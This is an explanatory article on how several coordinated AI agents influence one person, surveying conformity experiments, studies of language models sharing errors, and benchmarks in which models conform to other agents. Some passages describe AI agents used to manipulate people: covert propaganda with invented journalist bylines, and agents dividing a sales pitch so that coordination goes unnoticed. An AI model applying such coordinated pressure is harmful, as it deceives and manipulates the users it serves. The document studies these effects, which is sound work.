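# How several coordinated AI agents influence one person

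## When one person talks with several AI agents

AI agents are coordinated when they present a shared position to one person or pursue a shared goal towards that person. An agent here is a program that converses under a name or in a role, now almost always using a large language model, a system that has learned to write from enormous amounts of text. Psychologists have long known that a group of people can sway someone whom a single speaker does not. Whether a group of programs can do the same is a newer question. It covers pressure to conform, persuasion, and emotional dependence, which means needing an AI system's support so strongly that a person suffers without it or withdraws from other people.

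One-on-one chat is still the usual arrangement. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) reported that most users preferred it, at a time when OpenAI was testing group conversations in ChatGPT. Those conversations put up to 20 people in a chat with one AI. Chats between one person and several AIs also exist, in at least four forms.

### Four settings

The mildest form is a group discussion with AI personas. Gemini Notebook, Google's research assistant, turns documents that a user uploads into a spoken conversation between two AI hosts, who can also hold a formal debate. According to Google's *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook*, the listener can join by pressing a button, waiting for the hosts to call on them and asking a question aloud. The hosts answer from the documents, then resume their conversation. The feature dates from December 2024, when the product was called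 NotebookLM. Johnson (2024), in *NotebookLM gets a new look, audio interactivity and a premium version*, compared it to having a personal tutor. Google also warns of glitches, including random switches of speaker and a stray third voice.

A panel of AI advisers is closer to a second opinion. Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant for office work, has a mode called Model Council that puts the same question to a model from OpenAI and a model from Anthropic. According to gauravanand's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), Microsoft's blog post announcing the feature, each model writes a complete report, and a separate judge model then summarises where the two agree and differ. Microsoft tells users they can compare the results and choose among them "with higher confidence", though whether agreement between the models justifies that extra confidence is a separate question.

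*Nomi.AI*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes an app whose users create AI companions, pick a relationship for each (friend, romantic partner, mentor) and give them traits such as affectionate or shy. Users can then put several companions into one group chat and watch them interact. This means a lonely user can create a whole circle of friends designed to suit their taste.

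In the last setting, the person does not know that the agents are machines. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two covert propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose operators had used ChatGPT. The Iranian network used the bylines of seven invented Western journalists, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) put its output at nearly 100 articles. It also posted comments in bulk. A reader who saw several of these bylines would have had good reason to think they belonged to different people. This is closer to reading than to conversation, but commenting accounts can reply, and then the difference is slight.

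### What "coordinated" can mean

The simplest form of coordination is a single script, which a designer writes and divides among the agents. Researchers like this method because it keeps the content fixed. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2025), Song, Tan and colleagues had one, three or five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 deliver the same arguments.

An operator can also give several agents the same instruction, such as to oppose whatever the user believes, and leave the rest to the model. The agents' wording then varies from message to message, but their position stays the same. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes a group chat in which three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o opposed the participant from start to finish.

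Coordination through a shared goal is looser and harder to spot, because the agents need not repeat each other or even agree. One could praise an insurance policy while another worries about burst pipes and a third raises a weak objection for the others to answer. All three messages help sell the policy, but a reader who looks for repeated phrases will find none.

Finally, several agents with different names may run on the same model. Their portraits and manners may differ, but they will give much the same answer to many questions because they share the same training. An operator who wants to offer a range of views can therefore end up with coordinated agents by accident. Model Council at least uses models from two companies, although both may still have been trained on much of the same text.

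The number of AI agents in a conversation is no guide to how many independent opinions they represent. People in a group usually form their opinions somewhat independently, since each has their own observations and experiences. But as Song and colleagues point out, it is trivial to set up many AI agents on one source of data, so the number of agents that hold an opinion has no bearing on whether it is accurate.

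Agreement between two AI advisers is stronger evidence when their mistakes are independent, but a person can't tell from the agreement alone whether the mistakes are independent. Suppose two advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right 81 times in 100 and both wrong once, so when they agree, they are right in 81 of 82 cases, or about 99 percent of the time. If they are one model under two names and always make the same mistakes, they always agree and are right 90 percent of the time, the same as one adviser alone.

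### Kinds of influence

The standard account of why people give way to others comes from *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, a 1955 paper by the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard. They complained that their colleagues used the word "group" for many different pressures, and they distinguished two of them. Normative influence leads people to conform to others' positive expectations, in order to be accepted or to avoid standing out. Informational influence leads people to accept what others say as evidence about reality.

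OpenTextBC's *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, from a psychology textbook, gives everyday examples of informational and normative influence. A traveller who gets off a plane at an unfamiliar airport and follows the crowd because he believes it is heading to the baggage carousel is under informational influence. He does not care what the crowd thinks of him. Someone who buys shoes she cannot really afford because she wants to belong among the people who wear them is under normative influence, since she has learned nothing about the shoes themselves.

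Deutsch and Gerard thought that normative and informational influence commonly occur together, but that each can occur without the other. A person can say things he doesn't believe because they match what others believe. He can also take an opponent's view as evidence without any wish to agree with the opponent.

Conformity is the broader term for a shift in a person's answer or behaviour towards that of a group, whatever the reason. A diner who meant to tip 10 percent but leaves 20 after seeing what everyone else left has conformed. Compliance is outward agreement without a change of belief. An employee who praises the boss's plan in a meeting but tells a friend that evening that it will fail has complied. Simply Psychology's *Understanding Conformity* links compliance mainly with normative influence, which makes sense, since a show of agreement is enough to win acceptance. Conversion is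 a change of belief that lasts after the pressure has gone. A student whose flatmates persuade her that the tap water is safe, and who still drinks tap water ten years later in another city, has converted.

These distinctions matter when the group consists of software. A user may type "fair enough" because three chatbots have convinced him or because he wants them to stop pressing him. An experimenter who looks only at that reply cannot tell conversion from compliance, and the two have very different consequences. Lee and Lee therefore asked their participants about both.

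### Computers as social actors

People might want a program's approval, odd as that seems, and so be open to normative influence from it. The best-known reason to take this idea seriously is the "computers are social actors" research that Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves began at Stanford in the 1990s. Its central claim is that people automatically apply social rules to machines, even though they know machines are not people. Reeves and Nass (1996) drew on 35 studies for this claim in *The Media Equation*.

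People are kinder about a lesson when the teacher asks how it went than when a stranger does. Reeves and Nass tested whether people extend the same courtesy to a computer. In individual sessions, 22 people used a computer that displayed only black-and-white text and buttons. It taught them twenty facts about Americans, tested them, and then said that it had done a great job. Half of the participants rated its performance on the same computer, and the other half answered identical questions on a second computer across the room. Those who stayed at the first computer rated it more favourably on twenty of twenty-two adjectives, and their ratings varied less. Participants were also franker when they answered on paper instead of on a second computer.

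All of the participants used computers daily, and some wrote programs. They all denied having been polite to a computer. When asked, they also said they assumed that a single programmer was behind both computers, yet they had treated the second computer as an outsider to whom they could speak freely.

Reeves and Nass also tell a story about a US congressional hearing where the entertainer Shari Lewis testified on television violence with her hand puppet, Lamb Chop. Lewis projected her voice so that the puppet appeared to make a statement. A senator then asked, "Miss Lewis, do you agree with Lamb Chop?" Nobody laughed right away. The senators had responded to the puppet as if it were a second witness.

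Reeves and Nass's research dealt almost entirely with one person and one machine. They would take an established finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer, and run the study again. Two people solving a puzzle became a person and a computer solving a puzzle. Politeness and flattery pass between two parties, so the experiments used pairs, and no computer of the time could have taken part in a group discussion anyway. Lee and Lee observe that later work mostly continued to study one user with one agent.

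The early exceptions concerned voices. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, a forerunner of *The Media Equation*, found that people treat different voices as distinct agents. Lee and Nass (2004), in *The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech*, then tested whether more voices persuade more. Forty students listened to five favourable customer reviews for each of three obscure novels. Half heard all the reviews in one synthetic voice, and half heard the same reviews in five different synthetic voices. On a ten-point scale, the five-voice group rated the books 5.63 on average, compared with 4.51 for the one-voice group. The five-voice group also expected other readers to like the books more.

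Lee and Nass repeated the study with forty new students to check whether the effect depended on listeners mistaking the voices for recordings of people. The students first read how speech synthesis works and tried it themselves. The gap remained, at 5.64 against 4.66, so hearing five voices still had an effect on students who knew how easily a computer produces a new one.

This experiment is the closest the older literature comes to showing that several machines influence a person more than one does, but it doesn't show that. Each group had only twenty people. A more serious problem is that the five texts were edited versions of real Amazon reviews, and the web page presented them as customer reviews, so listeners who imagined five reviewers were correct. The different voices helped them keep five human opinions apart, which is different from hearing five programs that share an opinion of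 their own. The students also only listened and filled in a form, without talking back.

A later study did not reproduce the politeness finding. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants, where the original had about ten in each condition. The average rating was 5.7 on both the same computer and the other one. Heyselaar's preferred explanation is that people respond socially to technology only while it is new. On that view, people may still respond socially to chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that they do, because chatbots are recent and give far more social cues than a desktop computer, but this is an expectation rather than a test result. Heyselaar also mentions another possibility, which bears directly on groups of agents. People today are used to devices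 that share everything through the cloud, so participants may have been polite to both computers because they assumed the first would see what they told the second.

### Does the group add anything?

The question, then, is whether several agents influence a person more than one agent would when the content is the same. The last clause is essential. Five agents normally write more than one agent does and bring more arguments, and more arguments might persuade from any mouth. A fair test needs a single-agent control, a condition in which one agent delivers everything that the several agents deliver in the other condition. The difference between the two results is the amplification:

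amplification = influence of several agents − influence of one agent with the same content

If one agent moves people 6 points on a 100-point scale and five agents with the same material move them 8, the arguments account for 6 points and the amplification from using more agents is 2 points.

Several agents may well influence a person no more than one does. People may regard them as one machine repeating itself, and in many cases they would be right. Lee and Nass, summarizing earlier work on human speakers, list perceived independence among the conditions under which several sources persuade more than one. Without that perception, people have no informational reason to heed the group, since a second copy of the same source adds no evidence. Normative pressure also seems weak. Song and colleagues note that AI agents often lack the empathy, credibility and authority on which social influence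 among humans typically rests, and a user who disagrees with the agents can end the conversation.

Adding agents could even reduce persuasion. In Lee and Lee's group chats, participants who found the agents repetitive or scripted often inferred that the agents were applying coordinated pressure, and became more resistant. This is an example of reactance, in which people resist persuasion because it feels like a threat to their freedom to choose. One agent making the same arguments might have provoked less resistance.

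However, the participants who knew that one programmer was behind two computers still treated the computers as separate sources. Much depends on whether people respond to the number of voices they hear or the number of sources they believe are behind them. When agents pass for humans, these numbers are the same, because readers who take seven bylines for seven journalists have no reason to suspect a single machine. Finding no amplification among users who know they are talking to software would therefore offer little reassurance about fake accounts.

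## What experiments on human groups show about number, unanimity and independence

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people react when a group disagrees with them. Their results give a first idea of what to expect from groups of AI agents. The early experiments varied how many people disagreed with a participant. Later ones kept that number fixed and varied whether those people seemed to have reached their views separately, which is more relevant to AI agents that share a model.

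### Asch's line experiments

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, describes asking people a question so easy that they could hardly get it wrong by accident. Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and looked at two cards, one with a single vertical line and the other with three lines. They took turns saying aloud which of the three was the same length as the single line. Only one student was a real participant. The others had been told to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds, and the real participant sat near the end of the row, so he heard most of their answers before giving his own.

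People who compare the lengths of lines alone make mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. When the rest of the group gave a wrong answer, Asch's 123 participants repeated it in 36.8 percent of cases. About a quarter never gave way, while some gave way nearly every time. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) presents the research as a study of independence as much as of submission, although textbooks mostly emphasize the submission.

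In interviews afterwards, some of those who had yielded said they had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right, which is informational influence. Others had taken the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide, which is closer to normative influence. A few had gone along to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results, a motive that has little to do with the group. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so.

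Asch then varied the number of opponents. A single opponent had almost no effect, and participants erred 3.6 percent of the time. Two opponents raised the error rate to 13.6 percent and three raised it to 31.8 percent. Beyond three, the rate changed little, at 35.1 percent with four opponents, 37.1 percent with seven and 31.2 percent with fifteen.

Having one ally made far more difference to participants than facing a dozen extra opponents. When another person answered correctly, participants made a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group. They felt warmly towards this person but denied that he was the reason they had held out. Dissenters helped even when they were wrong. When a dissenter picked a line that was further from the truth than the majority's choice, errors dropped to 9 percent. A dissenter whose answer lay between the majority's and the correct one helped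 less, reducing errors by about a third.

The protection did not last if the ally changed sides. In one version, he answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, and participants began to err about as often as those who had faced a unanimous group from the start. In another, he left the room after six rounds, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, and errors also rose, but by less.

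Unanimity among people is hard to arrange, since one honest or stubborn person can break it. Asch had to recruit and coach his majorities. Someone who gives the same instruction to several AI agents gets unanimity with almost no effort.

### Replications

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with five accomplices and one real participant in each group. They recruited 210 people and analysed the answers of 202. Participants gave the group's wrong answer 33 percent of the time, close to the original result. The rate varied with the lines, from 10 percent on one round to 47 percent on another.

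Asch's participants lost nothing by being wrong, which might have made them careless. To test this, Franzen and Mader offered about half of their own participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, on top of a fee of 20 francs. Errors fell to 25 percent with the payment, so most of the effect remained. A franc is a small sum, and a larger one might have reduced errors further.

Franzen and Mader also asked five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, such as whether trade unions should have more power. When the accomplices said yes to that question, 72 percent of participants did too. When the accomplices said no, 29 percent of participants said yes. The average difference across the five questions was 38 percentage points. No participants answered these questions alone, so the results don't show how far the accomplices moved either group. The questions were also general, and many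 participants may have given them little thought. People might conform less on abortion or gun control.

The broadest evidence comes from *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 133 experiments that used Asch's line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. Error rates averaged 29 percent and ranged from 0 to 60 percent. Experiments that copied Asch's lines and procedure exactly averaged 25 percent, so Asch's famous 37 percent is at the high end for an exact copy, but the effect itself is not in doubt. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and was higher in countries whose culture puts the group before the individual.

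In the American studies, Bond and Smith also found less conformity when participants saw the majority as outsiders. This finding was weaker in the worldwide data. If it holds for machines, AI agents should have less influence than a group of fellow students, because a computer program is clearly an outsider.

### Fitting in or learning something

Asch's experiment mixes normative and informational influence. The participant had to contradict his fellow students to their faces, but he also had reason to think that so many people could not all be wrong. Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two with 101 students at New York University. In their face-to-face version, one participant sat with three accomplices. In their anonymous version, four real participants sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. An assistant controlled the lights that supposedly showed each participant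 what the other three had chosen.

Of the 24 wrong group answers in each version, participants went along with an average of 7.08 when face to face and 5.92 when anonymous. These figures suggest that most of the influence did not depend on an audience. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the conformity that remained under anonymity to information, since people learn from childhood that other people's perceptions are usually reliable. But they also admitted that many participants had not understood that their answers were anonymous, so some of this conformity may have been normative.

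Another reason to treat the comparison with care is that each of these two conditions had only 13 participants. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* also notes that experiments of this kind compare different people in public and in private, so chance differences between them can distort the result. Bond and Smith, with far more data, found no significant difference in conformity between studies in which the majority learned the participant's answer and studies in which it did not, but only 14 of their 133 studies kept the answer from the majority.

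Deutsch and Gerard got their strongest result by telling some of the anonymous participants that their foursome was competing with other groups, and that each member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of tickets to a Broadway play. Although following the lights hurt a group's chances of winning, average errors more than doubled, from 5.92 to 12.47. Seven of the 15 participants in this condition mentioned, without prompting, that they had felt an obligation to the others. Franzen and Mader's payments in francs, which went to individuals, reduced errors.

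In the same study, participants made fewer errors if they wrote down their own answer before learning what the others had chosen. Face to face, those who wrote and signed their answer averaged 2.52 errors, compared with 7.08 for those who wrote nothing. Other participants, all anonymous, wrote on a pad and wiped it clean after each round, so that nobody else would know their first answer. They averaged 3.90 errors, compared with 5.92 for anonymous participants who wrote nothing.

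Deutsch and Gerard also considered how a machine might influence someone's judgment. Suppose a person judges which of two lines is longer, and an instrument that has always been right gives a different answer. The person might well reconsider, but would hardly do so to please the instrument. On this account, a machine can exert informational influence but almost no normative influence. In their own experiment, participants followed electric lights, but believed that other people were controlling them.

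### How influence grows with number

Bibb Latane, an American social psychologist, proposed a general rule for how the effect of other people depends on their number. His social impact theory treats people somewhat like light bulbs. The effect on a person depends on how strong the sources are (their status or ability), how close they are in space or time, and how many there are. Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, applied the theory to conformity. For the number of sources, the formula is

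I = s × N^t

In the formula I = sN^t, I is the impact on the person, such as the percentage of rounds on which he goes along with the group, and N is the number of people who put forward the view. The constant s is the impact of a single person in that situation, because N^t equals 1 when N is 1. The exponent t is below 1, so each additional person adds less than the one before.

Latane and Wolf estimated these values from a 1968 experiment by Harold Gerard and colleagues, in which 154 high school students faced between one and seven opponents. The best fit was s = 14 and t = 0.46, so impact grew roughly with the square root of the number of opponents:

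- For N = 1, impact is 14 × 1 = 14 percent.
- For N = 3, it is 14 × 1.66 = 23 percent.
- For N = 5, it is 14 × 2.10 = 29 percent.

Five opponents thus have about twice the impact of one, not five times.

Similar curves appear in different situations. Latane and a colleague asked 1,008 people on the Ohio State University campus to sign their names under "yes" or "no" on questions about the local newspapers. Some sheets already had signatures in one column. A single earlier signature swayed 20 percent of the people who would otherwise have chosen the other column. Conformity kept growing up to twelve signatures, the largest number on any sheet, with an exponent of 0.38, even though participants had never met the signatories and nobody had argued with them. In Latane and Harkins (1976), *Cross-modality matches suggest anticipated stage fright a multiplicative power function of audience*, participants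 looked at pictures of audiences of one to sixteen people and adjusted the loudness of a tone or the brightness of a light to match how tense they would feel in front of each one. Tension grew with audience size with an exponent of about 0.6.

Asch's results fit the formula badly. If each added opponent has less effect than the one before, the first should have the largest effect, but in Asch's experiments the first had almost none and the third had the most. Latane and Wolf suggested that his college students trusted their eyes so much that it took two opponents to bring them to the point of yielding. This may be right, but the explanation was proposed after the results were known.

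Sarah Tanford and Steven Penrod (1984), in *Social Influence Model*, proposed an S-shaped curve instead. Influence starts low, rises steeply with the second and third person, and then levels off. Bond and Smith give the formula as

I = exp(−4 × exp(−N^1.75))

where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and I runs from 0 to a maximum of 1. One opponent produces 23 percent of the maximum, two produce 87 percent and three more than 99 percent. The table sets both formulas beside Asch's results. To make the curves comparable, it takes 35 percent as the maximum for the S-shaped one.

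| Opponents | Errors in Asch's experiment | Latane and Wolf's power function | Tanford and Penrod's S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 14% | 8% |
| 2 | 14% | 19% | 30% |
| 3 | 32% | 23% | 35% |
| 4 | 35% | 26% | 35% |
| 5 | not tested | 29% | 35% |

The S-shaped curve has the right general shape for Asch's data but rises too early. The power function is based on data from younger participants, so it should not be expected to match Asch's percentages, but its shape does not fit his data either.

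Bond and Smith reviewed 133 experiments, but their results do not settle how conformity changes with the number of opponents. The power function, the S-shaped curve and a straight line all fitted the American studies about equally well. Bond and Smith had left out experiments with only one opponent, and a large part of the dispute is about the shape of the curve when opponents are few. The studies also differed in the lines they used, their participants and their dates, which could easily hide a difference between the effects of three opponents and eight.

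Nobody knows exactly how influence grows with group size. In both models, doubling an already large group far less than doubles its influence. The models differ on whether one person has much influence and whether adding people beyond three makes a meaningful difference.

### Separate people or one group

Asch's accomplices gave no reasons. They named a line and stopped. AI agents argue, so experiments on persuasion come closer to their case.

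In *Effects of Source Magnification of Cognitive Effort on Attitudes*, Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty (1981) varied the number of speakers and the number of arguments separately. Three speakers who each gave a different argument persuaded students more than one speaker who gave all three, and more than three speakers who all gave the same argument. The first comparison is the human equivalent of a single-agent control, and it shows that several people can be more persuasive than one person making the same arguments. The second shows that extra speakers add little if they only repeat an argument.

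Harkins and Petty attributed the effect to attention. Listeners tend to relax when the same speaker moves on to another argument, but a new speaker makes them listen carefully again. This predicts that extra speakers should make a weak case less persuasive, because careful listeners notice that the arguments are weak. Harkins and Petty did find that several speakers were less persuasive than one when the arguments were weak.

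*Information Utility and the Multiple Source Effect* (1987) varied what students believed about the speakers. When students thought the speakers had formed a committee, the advantage of several speakers over one shrank, though the arguments were the same. Listeners apparently make more effort when they expect each speaker to bring a separate view. Committee members have already talked to each other, so the third is less likely to know something that the first left out.

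In David Wilder's *Perception of Groups, Size of Opposition, and Social Influence* (1977), students watched recordings of other people's verdicts on a jury case before giving their own. Two groups of two people influenced them more than one group of four. Two groups of three influenced them more than one group of six, and three groups of two influenced them even more. The students seem to have responded to the number of groups rather than the number of people.

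This would explain some of the levelling off in Asch's experiment. Once three people have given the same wrong answer, the participant may see them as a group rather than as individuals, or suspect that the later ones are copying the earlier ones. Some of Asch's participants did suspect that the others were just following the first person to answer, but they often gave the majority's answer anyway.

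### Many reports that rest on one source

In the experiments by Wilder and by Harkins and Petty, the experimenter told students which people belonged together. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to work this out for themselves. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil tested how well people do this. Participants read news articles, most of which reached the same conclusion. The agreeing articles relied on different original sources in one condition and all on the same one in another. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the articles share a source, as it is when two advisers are really one model.

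Participants were about equally confident whether the agreement came from independent sources or went back to one source, even though they understood why the difference matters. In one of the experiments, they first said explicitly that agreement among independent sources is more believable, then read the articles and gave both kinds of agreement the same weight.

Treating repeated reports of one source as extra evidence may be partly reasonable. A reporter who cites a forecast may have checked it, or at least chosen it over others, so a second article that cites the same forecast can add a little evidence. *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus* (Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes, 2022) also points out that even different sources may have drawn on the same data, and participants could not tell whether they had. When the researchers made it clear that the original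 sources were independent, people gave more weight to independent agreement. The illusion therefore depends on how clearly people can see the connections between sources, and readers of ordinary news seldom see them so clearly.

### What to expect from AI agents

If people react to agents as they do to other people, three agents should influence someone more than one does, and going from three to five should add less. How much less depends on the model. With the values in the table, the power function gives a gain of 9 points from one agent to three and another 6 from three to five. The S-shaped curve gives no gain from three to five. A single agent that disagrees with the others should weaken their influence considerably, and it might even win the person over if Serge Moscovici was right that a minority can persuade by being consistent.

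Several agents with different arguments should also be more persuasive than one agent with all of them, if the arguments are good. Dividing a weak case among five agents could backfire.

If normative pressure from software is as weak as it seems, most of the agents' influence will be informational, and it should be strongest on questions that people find hard. Deutsch and Gerard's participants conformed more often when they had to judge the lines from memory. According to Franzen and Mader, a 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues found that paying people to be accurate cut conformity on easy questions but raised it on difficult ones. People who care about a hard question look for help, as many users of AI advisers do. Normative pressure may still matter, however. A small shared stake, the theatre tickets, was enough to create a sense of obligation among strangers who could not see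 each other, and an app can easily tell its user that he and three agents are a team.

Research on independence suggests that the influence of several agents depends on whether people see them as one system. People who do should discount the agents, as Wilder's students discounted the members of a single group, so five agents should have little more influence than one. People who miss the common source should be influenced about as much as they would be by five independent advisers. How people see the agents may depend on the display, since separate names and faces suggest separate sources, while a single logo suggests one.

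A line of small print saying that all the agents run on the same model may not stop people from treating the agents' agreement as independent. Participants in the study by Yousif and his colleagues were given equivalent information and made almost no use of it. An experiment could test this by showing everyone the same agents and messages, but telling only some participants, prominently, that a single model wrote all the messages.

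## Why AI agents agree with each other, and how much their agreement is worth

AI agents often agree without being told to. They may run on the same model, or on different models that learned from much of the same text. They may also read each other's answers during a conversation and change their own to match. In these cases, someone who treats each agreeing agent as separate evidence will be too confident, as readers are when several news articles rely on one source. The more often the agents make the same mistakes, the more overconfident that person will be.

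### Models that make the same mistakes

Two capable AI models will agree on most test questions because both are right, so their wrong answers are better evidence of whether they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests from two public leaderboards. The first covered 71 models, and each question had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. The second covered 349 models, and questions usually had ten options. There, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

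Some wrong answers look plausible to everybody, so models can easily agree more often than random guessing would predict. But a few pairs agreed surprisingly often. When a Google model and one from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87 percent of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or were built on the same design. More accurate models made fewer errors, but those errors were more likely to be shared, even between models from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

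Picking AI advisers from different companies reduces their shared errors only a little. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of 15 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A correlation of 0 means two models err independently, and a correlation of 1 means they always err on the same questions. On a mix of tests, the correlation averaged 0.53 for models of the same family and 0.46 for models of different families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

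In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found a larger difference between same-family and mixed pairs when they read models' judgments from their internal activity instead of their written answers. The correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Even so, both models in a mixed pair accepted a false claim 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.8 percent for same-family pairs. With another method of reading the activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

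### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose someone thinks yes and no are equally likely and asks an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time. If the adviser says yes, the odds on yes become 70 to 30, or 7 to 3. Each further independent adviser who says yes multiplies the odds by 7/3 again, so after three of them the odds are

(7/3) × (7/3) × (7/3) = 343/27 ≈ 12.7 to 1

This is a probability of about 93 percent. If the three advisers are copies of one, it stays at 70 percent.

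Different models fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett and colleagues give an exact formula for two of them. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ (the Greek letter rho), then

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is how often two advisers would both be wrong if their errors were independent, and correlation accounts for the rest of their joint error rate. Two advisers who are each wrong 30 percent of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, are both wrong 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.21 = 25.8 percent of the time. They are both right 65.8 percent of the time. When they agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right in 65.8 of 91.6 cases, or 72 percent, which is hardly better than the 70 percent for one adviser alone.

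For larger groups, a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish used for surveys gives the effective number of independent sources, meaning how many independent opinions a set of n correlated opinions is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective number of answers from the variance of their average, a measure of how much the average fluctuates. For n independent answers, this variance is v/n, where v is the variance of a single answer. A correlation of ρ between answers raises it to v × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)/n, because shared errors do not cancel out. The effective number is the number of independent answers whose average would have the same variance.

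Five agents with a correlation of ρ = 0.8 are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8) = 5/4.2, or about 1.2 independent sources. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number of independent sources cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here.

| Correlation between errors | What five agents are worth | Upper limit for any number of agents | How often two advisers, each right 70% of the time, are right when they agree |
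|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | none | 84% |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 72% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 70% |

Correlations measured in panels of different models tend to be near the table's 0.4 row. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the right answer. Over 1,000 pairs of sentences, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent judges. By a rougher estimate, ten people were worth 5.8. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.59, so together they were worth about 1.3. The models in Copilot's Model Council come from the same two companies, but they may err together more or less often than these two.

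All nine models agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1 percent of those. Nine independent judges of the same ability would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. The models' unanimous answers were still more reliable than their split ones, where the majority was wrong 37 percent of the time.

Kohli sorted the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them, to check whether judges share errors because some questions are hard for everyone rather than because the judges have shared origins. Difficulty explained only 7 to 14 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

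Other panels had similar results. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software provided about as much information as 1.6 independent evaluations. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84 percent of the Colombian law questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

Kish's formula may overstate how much a large group's agreement is worth, because Chen proved that the correlation between pairs does not determine how often a whole group fails at once. When 67 models attempted the same 330 mathematics problems, all of them failed on 17, about two and a half times as many as expected from the pairwise correlations. However, the models may not all have given the same wrong answer, and 17 problems is a small number to base a conclusion on.

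A person who does not know the right answer can still catch some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If two models say yes to both questions, both have made a mistake. This check exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. In the rest, at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a confident correct answer.

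### Agents that follow each other

Agents that begin with different answers can end up agreeing. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) adapts Asch's experiment to language models with BenchForm, a test of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answers each question alone, then again after six other agents have all given the same wrong answer. The conformity rate is the share of its initially correct answers that the model changes.

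GPT-4o abandoned 24 percent of its correct answers, and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the 11 models, abandoned 10 percent. In Alibaba's Qwen2 series, a small version abandoned 95 percent, while a version ten times larger abandoned 29 percent.

The group's record also mattered. GPT-4o's rate rose to 38 percent when the six agents had answered correctly in earlier rounds. When the agents had been wrong earlier and then gave the right answer, Llama 3 70B abandoned its own correct answer 70 percent of the time. This is closer to the opposite of conformity, since the model moved away from the group, but Weng and colleagues count it as conformity.

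Two of the models were also asked to explain their answers. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, but the larger Qwen2 model did so in only 7 of 260. A model's account of its reasons seems no more reliable than the accounts of Asch's participants, who underestimated how often they had yielded to the group.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that AI models conform more to participants described as members of their own group. They tested 12 publicly downloadable models against seven participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer 13.3 percent of the time when no groups were mentioned, 16.7 percent when the others belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6 percent when they belonged to another. Even with meaningless labels, models assigned to Group Blue followed Group Green only 4.2 percent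 of the time. The rate was 17.4 percent when the others were described as AI assistants and 11.8 percent when they were described as human. Li, Liu and Feng (2026), in *From Single to Societal*, likewise found that agents conform more to agents with the same persona.

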